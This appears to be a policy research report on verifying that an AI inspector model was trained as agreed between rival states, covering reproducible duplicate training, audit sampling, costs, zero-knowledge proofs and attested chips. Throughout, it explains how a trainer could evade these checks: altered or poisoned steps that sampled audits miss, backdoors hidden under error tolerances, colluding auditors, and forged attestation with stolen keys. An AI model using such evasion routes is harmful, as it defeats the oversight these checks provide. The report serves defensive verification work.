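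Accidental disagreements are likely, especially if the two states write separate software. The bitwise comparison tool that Zhou and colleagues built for ByteDance works much like the search for the first differing operation. It has helped diagnose 20 production problems, including threads finishing in an unpredictable order and two training programs that excluded different words from the loss. It has also detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption. A and B should find most of their bugs by training small models together before the real run.

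They could also agree on how many failures are plausible. At ByteDance's error rate, a run of the inspector's size has less than a 1% chance of an error. If A blamed a different faulty chip in each of three runs in a row, the chance of that coincidence would be less than one in a million. This calculation is harder to apply to software bugs, because one bug can spoil every run.

A state could also use a false hash as a veto. If a mismatch led to a new toss, A could test its own copy in private and publish a false hash whenever it disliked the result. A and B should therefore keep the same seed after a mismatch. They can do this because the search shows whose result is correct. A real chip fault would then delay the run but not ruin it. In the example, A could resume from the last matching state and repeat the remaining 66,784 steps, or 42% of the run. If the states compared hashes every 8,000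 steps during training, A would repeat at most 8,000.

### Deadlines

Without a deadline, A could delay its answers forever. With a short one, A could block B's messages until B missed it, and then claim victory. Nehab and colleagues describe this problem for blockchains, where designers usually assume that an attacker can block messages for up to a week in total. Searching 160,000 steps by repeated halving would take 18 rounds, or more than four months if every round allowed a week. Existing systems avoid this by giving each party one allowance of time for all its moves, like a chess clock. Verde's four rounds would also help. But as *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) notes, nobody can confirm a result until the time allowed for a challenge has passed.

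The treaty must specify what happens if A misses its deadline. If the inspector doesn't go into use, A can avoid inspection by staying silent. If B's file goes into use instead, B has a reason to block A's messages and install a false file. Using B's file seems better if A can send its answers by several routes, such as through other governments, and can reopen the case later by showing where B's run went wrong. The deadline should then allow time for both the re-running and the longest plausible interruption. If the training took 30 days, re-running 5.3% of it at the same speed would take about 38 hours.

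### A neutral site

The alternative is to train the inspector in one place that both states watch, such as the mutually verified data center that Harack and colleagues propose. The system overview describes an evaluation room that A and B could adapt for training. It contains at least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The computers are built from different supplies, and each is cut off from the outside. Fiber-optic splitters send every input to all the machines, and no output leaves the room until the machines agree. Both sides can inspect the splitters because these consist only of fused glass.

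If the machines trained the inspector in parallel, this would be duplicate training under one roof. A could then contribute records that B's staff may not see, which duplicate training in separate data centers does not allow. But B's machine would be processing A's secrets, so the guards would have to make sure that it sends nothing out. A machine can leak one bit each time it deliberately causes a disagreement, so the system overview suggests a limit on failures, beyond which the states would become suspicious. How to install such machines securely and supply them with power is still an open question.

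A shared site also makes more sense for an agreement among many countries. According to Uppsala University (2026), multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. This is partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and partly because states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. But if the site had only one set of chips, every country would have to trust whoever made them.

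### Challenging one trainer afterwards

One state could also train the inspector and let the other challenge the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes this for a client that hires a trainer and an auditor. If the auditor's re-run gives a different result, the trainer and auditor search for the step where their runs diverged. The client can then refuse the model, sue the trainer, or, if another auditor disagrees, dispute the first auditor's finding.

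B can also check only part of the run. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the trainer seals its records before a random draw picks the steps to replay. In a test of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, the draw picked ten steps. The verifier replayed seven of them successfully and stopped at the eighth. It had replayed 34 steps in total by then, because checking a step also involved repeating some of the steps before it. The test trained only small add-on matrices and took about six minutes, so it is weak evidence of how much computing the check would take for a full model.

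If B repeats A's whole training run before the inspector goes into use, B gets the same protection as in parallel training, but the inspector is ready later. This suits a state that has enough chips but can't free them all at once. Sampling suits a state that lacks the chips for a full run, and it also works for frequent small updates to an inspector that both sides have already trained in full. For the first inspector, two full runs are better if both states can carry them out and have access to the training material.

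## What re-running a training run costs

Whether A and B can afford two full runs depends on the inspector's size and how much slower reproducible training is. Open-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, is the closest existing thing to the checks an inspector would need. Training its 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

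### One stream of text for any number of chips

An ordinary training program deals out its text according to the number of GPUs, so 48 chips and one chip would form different batches from the same dataset. Open-1B's program first turns the dataset into a single stream, and only then divides it. Three random number generators determine the stream:

- One picks which of the four text collections supplies the next document.
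- One shuffles the files within each collection.
- One shuffles the documents within each file.

All three start from the run's fixed seed. For the files and documents, the program also mixes in a hash of the collection's name. It can't use Python's built-in hash, because that gives a different value each time a program starts. A and B's specification would have to settle many details this small.

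The program then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU reads a window, but each step still uses the same windows. With 48 GPUs, GPU 5 reads windows 5, 53, 101 and so on, while with 24 it would read 5, 29, 53 and so on. After a crash, the program can continue the stream exactly from a small record of the number of documents used from each collection, the state of the first generator and the unfinished window.

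### Adding the gradients in a fixed order

For most of the run, each step used 1,152 windows, or 24 per GPU. The program adds up their gradients at three levels:

1. Each GPU processes its 24 windows in six groups of four, and adds the six gradients in order.
2. The eight GPUs in a machine divide the gradient into eight parts. Each GPU collects all eight versions of one part and adds them in order, from GPU 0 to GPU 7.
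3. The six machines add their totals in pairs: ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).

Donaghy and colleagues replaced Nvidia's communication library, which sets its own order of addition, with routines that always add in the order above. Averaging also needs a fixed rule because chips divide differently. To divide by 6, an ordinary processor divides directly, while an Nvidia GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, so the results can differ in the last digit. Open-1B's program therefore uses multiplication on every chip.

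The pairing works best when the number of machines is a power of two. In a test of a single exchange between machines, the fixed order took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's library with two machines, 1.59 times as long with four and 3.5 times as long with six. A and B could avoid some of the delay by choosing a power of two.

After every training step, each GPU hashes its batch and its share of the weights, optimizer state and gradients. An auditor replays the step on one computer and compares the result with these hashes. The audit program runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers, and ordinary x86 and ARM processors, so a state without Nvidia chips could check steps on its own processors, though slowly.

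The hash at the end of the run only commits Gensyn to a claim about the training. People prove that claim by replaying the steps and getting the same hashes, so Donaghy and colleagues overstate what the hash does when they write that it proves the training went as declared.

### What Gensyn paid for reproducibility

On one machine with eight H100s, a well-optimized PyTorch version of the same model processed 288,000 tokens a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Gensyn's reproducible routines processed 23,600 in the same format, about a twelfth of that speed. Gensyn therefore trained Open-1B in 8-bit arithmetic, which reached 42,100 tokens a second, still 6.8 times slower than PyTorch. On six machines the gap narrowed to 5.2 times, because the cluster's slow network limited PyTorch more.

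These comparisons leave out the 6 seconds of hashing per step, which add up to 5.6 of the run's 27.8 days. With hashing included, training Open-1B took 6.7 times as long as it would have with PyTorch on the same six machines, using about 32,000 GPU-hours instead of about 4,700.

In early attempts at 8-bit training, the gradients in one part of the model grew until training became unstable. A standard remedy is to round numbers up or down at random, which breaks reproducibility unless the random choices also come from the seed. Gensyn instead recomputed the 8-bit scale from the weights at every step, which added about 2% to the time. The finished run's loss still drifted about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run with the same recipe, where the final loss was about 2.6.

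The larger loss in quality came from training on less text, because slow training left less computing for it. OLMo 2 1B, the Allen Institute for AI's model, trained on ten times as much text, but its lead over Open-1B varied by subject. OLMo 2 1B scored 25.1 to Open-1B's 16.8 on a test of reasoning about numbers in reading passages, and 50.1 to 30.0 on trivia questions. Open-1B did better on a set of hard science questions, 36.2 to 26.1, and the two were nearly level on a broad test of academic knowledge. Neither model could judge data-center records reliably.

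Open-1B also stops after pretraining, while an inspector would learn its job in the fine-tuning that follows. Gensyn wrote the proprietary routines, ran the training and built the audit program, so the audits are not independent of the trainer.

### Covering every step

Gensyn proposes a shared audit in which each volunteer does a modest amount of work. At the per-GPU speed of Gensyn's eight-GPU machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step. Gensyn released checkpoints only every 100 steps, so to check a step in between, an auditor must first replay the steps since the last checkpoint, about 50 on average. It therefore makes more sense to give each volunteer a whole stretch of 100 steps, which takes about 25 hours on one H100. Repeating the entire run this way would take about 21,000 GPU-hours, not counting the hashing. That is less than the original run took because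 a lone GPU doesn't wait for a network.

A partial audit can easily miss a single altered step. If auditors replay 1,000 of the run's 80,957 steps at random, they have a 1.2% chance of hitting it. Volunteers who pick their own steps at random also repeat each other's work. After 80,957 random replays, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked. Checking all of them would take about 960,000 replays on average, 12 times as many as with a central list that assigns each step.

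Assigning each step to several auditors protects against auditors who falsely report it as correct, provided that the assignment is random and happens only after the trainer has published all its hashes. If a tenth of the auditors secretly work for the trainer and each step goes to three auditors, the chance that an altered step goes only to auditors working for the trainer is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If half of the auditors work for the trainer, getting the chance down to about one in a thousand takes ten auditors per step.

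This works only if the trainer can't sign up thousands of fake volunteers. A and B would do better with a fixed list of universities, laboratories and other governments as auditors. The auditors would also need the training data and the weights, and a state that obtained the weights could search privately for records that the inspector misjudges.

### A cost model

The cost of full re-running is roughly

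cost = G × r × n × p + S

Here G is the number of GPU-hours one ordinary run takes, r is how many times longer the reproducible version takes, n is the number of full runs, p is the price of a GPU-hour, and S is the cost of storing checkpoints.

For an H100, p is $2.95 an hour, the rental price on November 28, 2026 reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is close to the $2.80 for March 2026 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, whose index tracks rental prices across the market. Large cloud companies charge more. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.19 an hour in August 2026 for reserved H100s in most US regions, which would raise the H100 totals below by about three quarters. At $2.95, Open-1B's 32,000 GPU-hours would cost about $94,000, and the PyTorch version about $14,000.

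G depends on the kind of inspector that A and B want.

**A small model from scratch.** In *Puro-2B* (2026), Luo, Cui and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took 22,514 GPU-hours on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards and cost about $6,900, or 31 cents an hour. The model scored close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is near the lowest possible cost for such a model. Luo and colleagues estimate that it would cost $719,000 to reproduce SmolLM3-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, and over $1.5 million to reproduce Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Much of the difference comes from the amount of training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on only 500 billion tokens, which took 6,300 hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips.

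*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured 246,513 H100-hours for the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Scaling that up by 8/7 gives about 282,000 H100-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter inspector from scratch. Chang and colleagues mention research runs of about 15,000 GPU-hours, but so little training would probably produce a much weaker inspector.

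Fine-tuning the existing Olmo base to follow instructions took another 4,169 hours, or about 4,800 when scaled to 8 billion parameters. This includes some reinforcement learning, which A and B could leave out.

r is plausibly 1.02 for Nvidia's deterministic mode on identical chips, up to about 1.6 for CertiSum across vendors, and up to 6.8 for Gensyn's routines. If each state does one run, n is 2.

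| Inspector | One ordinary run | Two runs, 2% slower | Two runs, 60% slower | Two runs, 6.8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, from scratch | $6,900 | $14,000 | $22,000 | $94,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, from scratch | $830,000 | $1.7 million | $2.7 million | $11.3 million |
| 8 billion parameters, fine-tune only | $14,000 | $29,000 | $45,000 | $191,000 |

The 60% column is the most relevant for rivals with different chips but the most speculative. CertiSum needs chips with fast 4-bit units, which the H100 lacks. Rhyner and colleagues measured its overhead against 4-bit training, which is usually faster than the 16-bit training behind the published GPU-hours, so the column may be too high. It could also be too low, because nobody has used CertiSum for more than 200 steps.

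Fine-tuning costs about a sixtieth as much as training from scratch, but it reuses a base model whose origin A and B cannot check. Training from scratch avoids inheriting any backdoor in that model, for about $800,000 more per run.

The totals also depend on how many independent runs each state wants. If both states had two separate teams repeat the work to guard against a bribed operator, the 8-billion-parameter inspector would cost $5.3 million at the 60% overhead. Time may matter as much as money, as each run on 1,024 H100s would take about 18 days at that overhead and 78 days at Gensyn's.

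### Storage, faults and experiments

If each checkpoint is 96 gigabytes, saving one every 100 steps, as in Open-1B, would take 154 terabytes of storage per state over a run of 160,000 steps. Saving one at every step would take 15,400 terabytes.

Open-1B's checkpoints store weights in 16 bits and optimizer averages in 32 bits. Each checkpoint takes 16 gigabytes, and all the checkpoints from the run take about 13 terabytes. The same format would reduce the inspector's checkpoints to 80 gigabytes each.

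With a checkpoint every 100 steps, storage would add a tenth to the $2.7 million total only if it cost about $860 a terabyte. That is many times the price of a hard disk, so S hardly matters. With a checkpoint at every step, storage would add a tenth at only $9 a terabyte, and it would become a major expense. A and B can avoid this by keeping a hash of every step and a full checkpoint only every hundred steps or so. The hashes take about 5 megabytes for the whole run.

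Chips also have more time to fail in longer runs. At a 60% overhead, the inspector's run would take about 450,000 GPU-hours, thirty times as long as the research runs. At ByteDance's rate of silent chip errors, the chance of at least one error across the two runs is about 38%, rising to about 87% with routines as slow as Gensyn's. A and B should therefore budget for a mismatch. If they compare hashes every 8,000 steps, an error costs at most about $67,000.

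The experiments before the final training run are likely to cost more than repeating that run. In the development of Olmo 3, trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings used 82% of all GPU-hours, and 68.5% of those in pretraining, according to Morrison and colleagues. At those rates, an inspector whose final run costs $830,000 would first need $1.8 million to $3.8 million of experiments. A and B don't have to repeat the experiments or make them reproducible, because only the final run produces the weights.

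If the specification required both states to regenerate training text from a teacher model, this could take more compute than the training. The Olmo team spent 4.9 million hours on AMD chips to generate and filter training data, although an hour on one of those chips does less work than an hour on an H100. Committing to the finished text avoids the need to generate it again.

### Who can afford it

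If A and B trained a new 8-billion-parameter inspector from scratch every year and fine-tuned it every month, the re-runs would cost about $3.2 million a year at a 60% overhead. That is far less than large AI companies spend on computing, and around 3% of the budget of either of two international inspection bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends well over €100 million a year checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The organization that monitors for nuclear tests with a worldwide network of sensors costs its members more than $100 million a year.

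Cost becomes a limit for larger models. Training just the base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 1.1 million GPU-hours, so two reproducible runs would cost about $10.6 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.788 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. Two runs of that size would cost about $26 million. The developers of the most capable models rarely publish their GPU-hours, but a run that used ten times as many as DeepSeek V3's would cost about $260 million to do twice. Two great powers could afford that, unlike an agency on the scale of the nuclear inspectorates.

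Smaller parties can repeat only much smaller runs. The table shows the largest run that a party could repeat once on its own, for three illustrative budgets.

| Budget for one run | Who might have it | Largest run at a 60% overhead | Largest run at 6.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A university group | Four fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter model | One such fine-tune |
| $1 million | A small state or a large foundation | 6 billion parameters from scratch | 1.4 billion parameters from scratch |
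| $100 million | A large treaty organization | Seven runs the size of DeepSeek V3's | One such run |

The middle row uses Olmo's ratio of compute to parameters. With Luo and colleagues' cheaper recipe, even a university group could repeat the training of a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch for about $11,000.

A and B and most large companies can therefore afford to repeat the full training run of an 8-billion-parameter inspector, but a third country with $1 million to spend could not quite afford it. The efficiency of the reproducible routines matters more to such countries than to the two main parties. At Gensyn's overhead, one run would cost them $5.7 million instead of $1.3 million.

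Prices can also move the limits. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model's main training effort at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 an hour. The same hours would cost $4.1 million at late November 2026 prices. Rental prices apply only if someone trustworthy owns the chips. A state that wants to use chips of its own design to check its rival must include the cost of making them, unless it makes them anyway for other uses.

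Third countries could share the work, as Gensyn proposes for volunteers. If 50 countries repeated the inspector's training, with each stretch of steps assigned at random to three of them, each country would pay about $80,000. If five of the 50 were secretly helping the trainer, the chance that a given altered step went only to those five would be about one in 2,000.

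## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware in place of re-running

A country can't check training by re-running it if it lacks the chips, and State B can't if the inspector is trained on records that State A keeps secret. Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware might instead provide evidence that takes little compute to check or that keeps the data hidden.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

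In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector's trainer would prove that it knows a dataset matching the published Merkle root, and that the agreed training steps turn this dataset into the weights with the published hash. The verifier would never see the dataset, and checking the proof would take far less work than repeating the training.

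Checking can be quick because a random test often exposes a wrong result without recomputing it. Freivalds' algorithm is such a test for matrix multiplication. Suppose X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), Y has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims that their product Z has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3). It multiplies Y by r to get (28, 38), then multiplies X by that to get (104, 236). Multiplying Z by r also gives (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, the last result would have been (104, 239). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this test takes about 50 million multiplications, while the full product takes 69 billion.

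A verifier who can't see the matrices needs a version that works on hidden numbers. Most proofs of training use the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 7 and claims that they add up to 19. The prover treats these numbers as values of the formula f(x, y) = 3 + x + 2y + xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1.

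1. The prover adds up the two values of y and sends the result, 8 + 3x. The verifier checks that x = 0 and x = 1 together give 8 + 11 = 19.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which the formula gives 20.
3. The prover sends f(4, y) = 7 + 6y. The verifier checks that y = 0 and y = 1 together give 7 + 13 = 20.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 6, which gives 43. The prover then has to show that f(4, 6) is 43 for the numbers it committed to.

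A prover who claimed a total of 20 would have to send a false formula in step 1 and another in step 3 to match it. The last value would then almost certainly disagree with the commitment. Checking a sum of a million numbers takes 20 rounds instead of two.

To use such tests, the trainer writes each training step as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications in which later operations can use earlier results. Some operations don't fit this form, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handles ReLU by splitting each input into its absolute value and its sign. Other systems publish a table of inputs and outputs, and the trainer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

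### Why the proofs use exact numbers

The matrix test fails with ordinary GPU arithmetic, because the two calculations round in different places and give slightly different answers even when the trainer is honest. Proof systems therefore scale fractions up to whole numbers, so that 0.123 might become 123, and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With the prime 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. Every operation is then exact, so the order of additions doesn't matter. A large prime also leaves a cheat almost no chance of passing a random test by luck.

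The proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs ran. To prove how the inspector itself was made, A and B would have to train it in the proof's arithmetic and give up the fast number formats that AI chips are built for.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof system in which both the prover and the verifier may round. The system accepts an honest result that is within a small error of the exact one, and almost always rejects a result whose error is above a larger limit. The result is theoretical, and the precision its analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the longest chain of operations. In training, that chain runs through every step, so a whole run would have to be proved in pieces. A system that accepts small errors might also accept the small changes toward a backdoor that get past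 the error tolerance in proof-of-learning.

### From logistic regression to deep networks

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature. Their 4-gigabyte dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Preparation that depended on the data took close to an hour. The final phase took the prover under 10 minutes and the verifier under half a minute, and the whole proof was under 350 megabytes. Re-running is much more efficient if the auditor may see the data. With the method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, training and auditing the same model took 7 seconds and required 106 kilobytes.

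Kaizen, from 2024, proves the training of deep networks. For each step, the trainer proves that it calculated the gradient and new weights correctly and that it holds a valid proof of the previous step. The proof of step 3 therefore also covers steps 1 and 2, so the verifier needs to check only the last proof, which stays the same size however long the run is.

In a comparison by Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026), Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, plus 218 seconds for the commitments. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 0.13 seconds to verify. At that speed, proving the 78,000 steps of the CIFAR-10 training run that Jia and colleagues used would take more than two years. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the trainer's work for all such proofs grows in proportion to the number of steps, however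 small the final proof is.

Sun and colleagues had been much faster in 2023, proving each update of an eight-layer network with more than 10 million parameters in under a second for a batch of 64 images. Their method combines similar operations from different layers and steps into one proof, regardless of the order in which training performed them. But Liu and Sharma note that each of these systems suits only particular kinds of model or training.

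### Proofs for fine-tuning and for test scores

Proving the training of language models first became feasible with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only small add-on matrices. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, also known as VeriLoRA, proved LoRA training steps for six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one training example per step. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The verifier needed less than 4 seconds per step. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar scheme that also combines all the steps into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes.

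A and B could bear costs at this level. By Liao and colleagues' figures, proving takes six to eight minutes per example for Llama 2 7B, which is close to the inspector's size. Proving one pass over 100,000 fine-tuning examples would then take about 10,000 to 13,000 GPU-hours, or at most about $40,000 at the H100 price used earlier. The verifier would need about 62 hours, and the commitments would fill 18 terabytes. A and B could train the base model twice, on data that both can see, and then have A prove only the training of a small add-on on its secret records.

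The add-ons change only one of the matrices in each layer, so the inspector may not learn enough. B also still can't read the secret examples. A valid proof would show that A used the data it committed to, but that data might include records of A's own violations labeled "harmless".

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well a finished model scores on test texts, despite having "proof of training" in its name. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the score without revealing the model's weights. The proof leaves out gradients and weight updates, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

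Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, and that verification takes less than half a second. They obtained these figures by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial data. A and B could use such a proof to show a third country how the inspector performs without sharing the weights. But like any test of behavior, it would probably miss a backdoor, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee of provenance.

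### The network-tap proposal

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design for proving the pretraining of the largest models. Earlier estimates put the cost of such proofs at hundreds of thousands of times that of training. Their design avoids most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation, in the GPU's own rounded arithmetic. They have not built it. It works as follows:

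1. **Commitment.** Before training, the trainer publishes the commitment to the description, data and starting weights discussed earlier. The auditor publishes a commitment to a secret random number.
2. **Opening test.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. **Training.** At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate results in each layer, and the trainer publishes them in a chain of hashes. Meanwhile, a device on the network cables hashes everything that the machines send each other.
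4. **Challenge.** When training ends, the auditor signs the last hash in the chain and only then reveals the random number, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
5. **Proof.** The trainer re-runs the chosen parts on its GPUs and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that proves it ran another program correctly. This program checks the results against the published roots and the network hashes, and checks the arithmetic that links them.

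The network tap gives the auditor a record that the trainer did not make. Without it, a trainer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place. The traffic also shows how many training steps the machines took, which would reveal a burst of extra steps at the end. But the tap can't record traffic between GPUs inside one machine. That matters little for the models that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have in mind, which train on thousands of GPUs. The inspector, however, can be fine-tuned on a single machine with eight GPUs, and a tap would record none of that training.

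The proof covers rounded arithmetic by checking that each result was rounded correctly. In a three-digit format, for example, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61. The checker can confirm this with whole numbers. The product 123 × 456 is 56,088, which differs from 56,100 by 12, and a correctly rounded result can be off by at most 50. In practice, a multiplication followed by an addition takes about 90 elementary checks, called constraints.

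The fast matrix test doesn't work on rounded numbers, so the trainer proves that a random sample of entries from each matrix product is correct. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will miss them all with a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling cuts the work of proving a step by a factor of roughly 100,000.

### The estimates behind it

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this comes from making the GPUs deterministic, the only large item they measured. Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100s took 1.6% to 8.2% longer with deterministic settings, depending on the length of the texts. They estimate that hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5%, assuming an optimized program that doesn't exist yet.

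The cost of the proofs is also an estimate. It assumes 90 constraints per operation, though the paper says the number could be from 50 to 150, and a proving speed the paper calls possibly optimistic. On these assumptions, proving a single operation would take 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $12, while proving a whole step would take seven hours and cost about $14,000. The paper proposes a mix of 10,610 challenges, ten of which cover whole steps, for about $326,000. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and that verification chips designed for the purpose would take six to ten years.

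The overhead is low because the method proves very little of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a single altered step goes undetected unless the auditor happens to choose it. An auditor who challenged ten whole steps in a run of 100,000 would have a 0.01% chance of choosing it. The smaller challenges cover more steps, but each checks only a small part of one.

They are more confident about catching secret additions to the data. If a trainer used twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks would have a 99% chance of detecting this. But by the same formula, it would take about 1,800 checks to have the same chance of detecting 250 extra documents in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, even if the trainer spread them evenly over the run.

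Proving every step would remove this weakness, but their formula, scaled down roughly to the inspector, puts the cost at about $1,700 per step, or about $280 million for 160,000 steps. Two full training runs on chips from different vendors would cost an estimated $2.7 million.

### Thirteen open problems

The proposal comes with a list of thirteen open problems:

| Area | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A faster test for rounded matrix products; fewer constraints per operation; a proof of the gradient computation for a whole language model in the GPU's own arithmetic |
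| Determinism | Deterministic attention gradients that slow them by less than 5%; one method of describing the arithmetic of different makers' chips |
| Hardware witnesses | An open-hardware tap that keeps up with 400 gigabits per second; a fixed match between network traffic and the trainer's numbers; a witness for traffic inside a machine; a way to tell faulty chips from tampering |
| Other kinds of training | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; runs spread over several data centers |
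| Tools | A converter from ordinary training code to the formal description |

The three problems with training types wouldn't affect a dense inspector that A and B train in one place on labeled examples. FoldAttention may already have solved the problem of attention gradients by using integer sums, which come out the same in any order.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard the proof of the gradient computation, or backpropagation, as the greatest risk, since a failure there would mean redesigning the whole scheme. They write in their overview that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million parameters or more, but Kaizen and zkDL both did so with about ten million. In the detailed entry, they claim only that nobody has done it for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. That is consistent with both earlier systems, which used exact numbers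 and much simpler networks.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the fast matrix test would work directly if GPUs trained in 8-bit integers and added the products as integers. CertiSum's 4-bit format already makes each sum of products exact, so the same test might apply to it. If so, the exact sums that let two vendors' chips agree bit for bit would also reduce the computation needed for the proofs, but nobody has combined the test with CertiSum.

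The tap raises a trust problem between rivals that better engineering may not solve. If B builds the device and installs it in A's data center, A will worry that it copies the traffic as well as hashing it. The basic design hides the traffic's content from B by mixing a secret key into the hashes. But the trainer and the tap share the key, and the security argument doesn't cover a trainer who colludes with the tap or tampers with it.

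### What attested hardware signs

Attested hardware takes a different approach, which leaves the arithmetic alone and relies on the chip. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The operating system, and whoever controls it, can't read or change what happens inside. To convince an outsider, the chip produces a signed statement:

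1. The verifier sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
2. The chip hashes the program it has loaded, along with its own firmware and security settings.
3. It signs these hashes and the random number with a private key that the maker installed.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the program's hash with the one it expects.

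The attestation statement identifies only the program, so the program has to record the data and the final weights. The inspector's training program would hash the data as it read them and would not start training unless the result matched the published commitment. At the end, it would add the hash of the final weights to the statement.

If the hardware works as designed, attestation covers every training step, including a single poisoned one, and A's secret records stay inside the chip. Training doesn't need reproducible arithmetic, because nobody re-runs it. No other method here offers all of this at close to normal speed.

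Nvidia introduced this protection for AI chips with the H100, under the name confidential computing. A protected GPU has to encrypt whatever it sends out. Tests have found that this slows a single GPU answering users' questions by less than about 7%. Training on several GPUs slows down more, because they exchange gradients at every step. Researchers who tried it in 2025 with four GPUs found that a step took eight times as long on average. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, and the company says they run nearly as fast as without encryption.

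### Physical attacks and the chip maker

Attested hardware is weakest against an attacker with physical access to the machine. In 2025 several university teams placed small devices between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing between them. Some teams recovered the keys that sign the processor's statements, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. One team showed that someone with a stolen key could make AI work appear to run under Nvidia's protection when it did not, because the GPU's protection depends on the processor it is attached to.

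Processor makers Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. This is reasonable for a cloud customer who worries mainly about hackers. But if A trains the inspector in its own data center, A is the possible attacker and has unlimited time with the machines. A stolen key would let A sign a valid statement for any weights, and the statement would show no trace of the theft. Guards from both sides at a neutral site would make the attack harder.

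The attacker might not need to open a machine. Whoever issues the maker's certificates could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, and a government could order the company to do it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the small number of firms that make such chips a liability for international verification. Chipmakers already face this kind of distrust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which the company denied.

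If each state instead used its own protected chip, both would have to run the training. Re-running the training on ordinary chips would then serve the same purpose, unless one side's data had to stay secret. In that case, A would face the same risk of leaks as at a neutral site.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares these methods with re-running for an inspector of 8 billion parameters.

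| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Cost | What the verifier sees | One altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the whole run | Its own chips and the agreed code | One more run, up to about 60% slower across vendors | All data and weights | Caught |
| Re-running sampled segments | Its own chips and the agreed code | A share of the run, plus storage | Some data and checkpoints | Usually missed |
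| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The cryptography and the proof software | At most about $40,000 for an add-on; impractical for pretraining | Commitments only | Caught |
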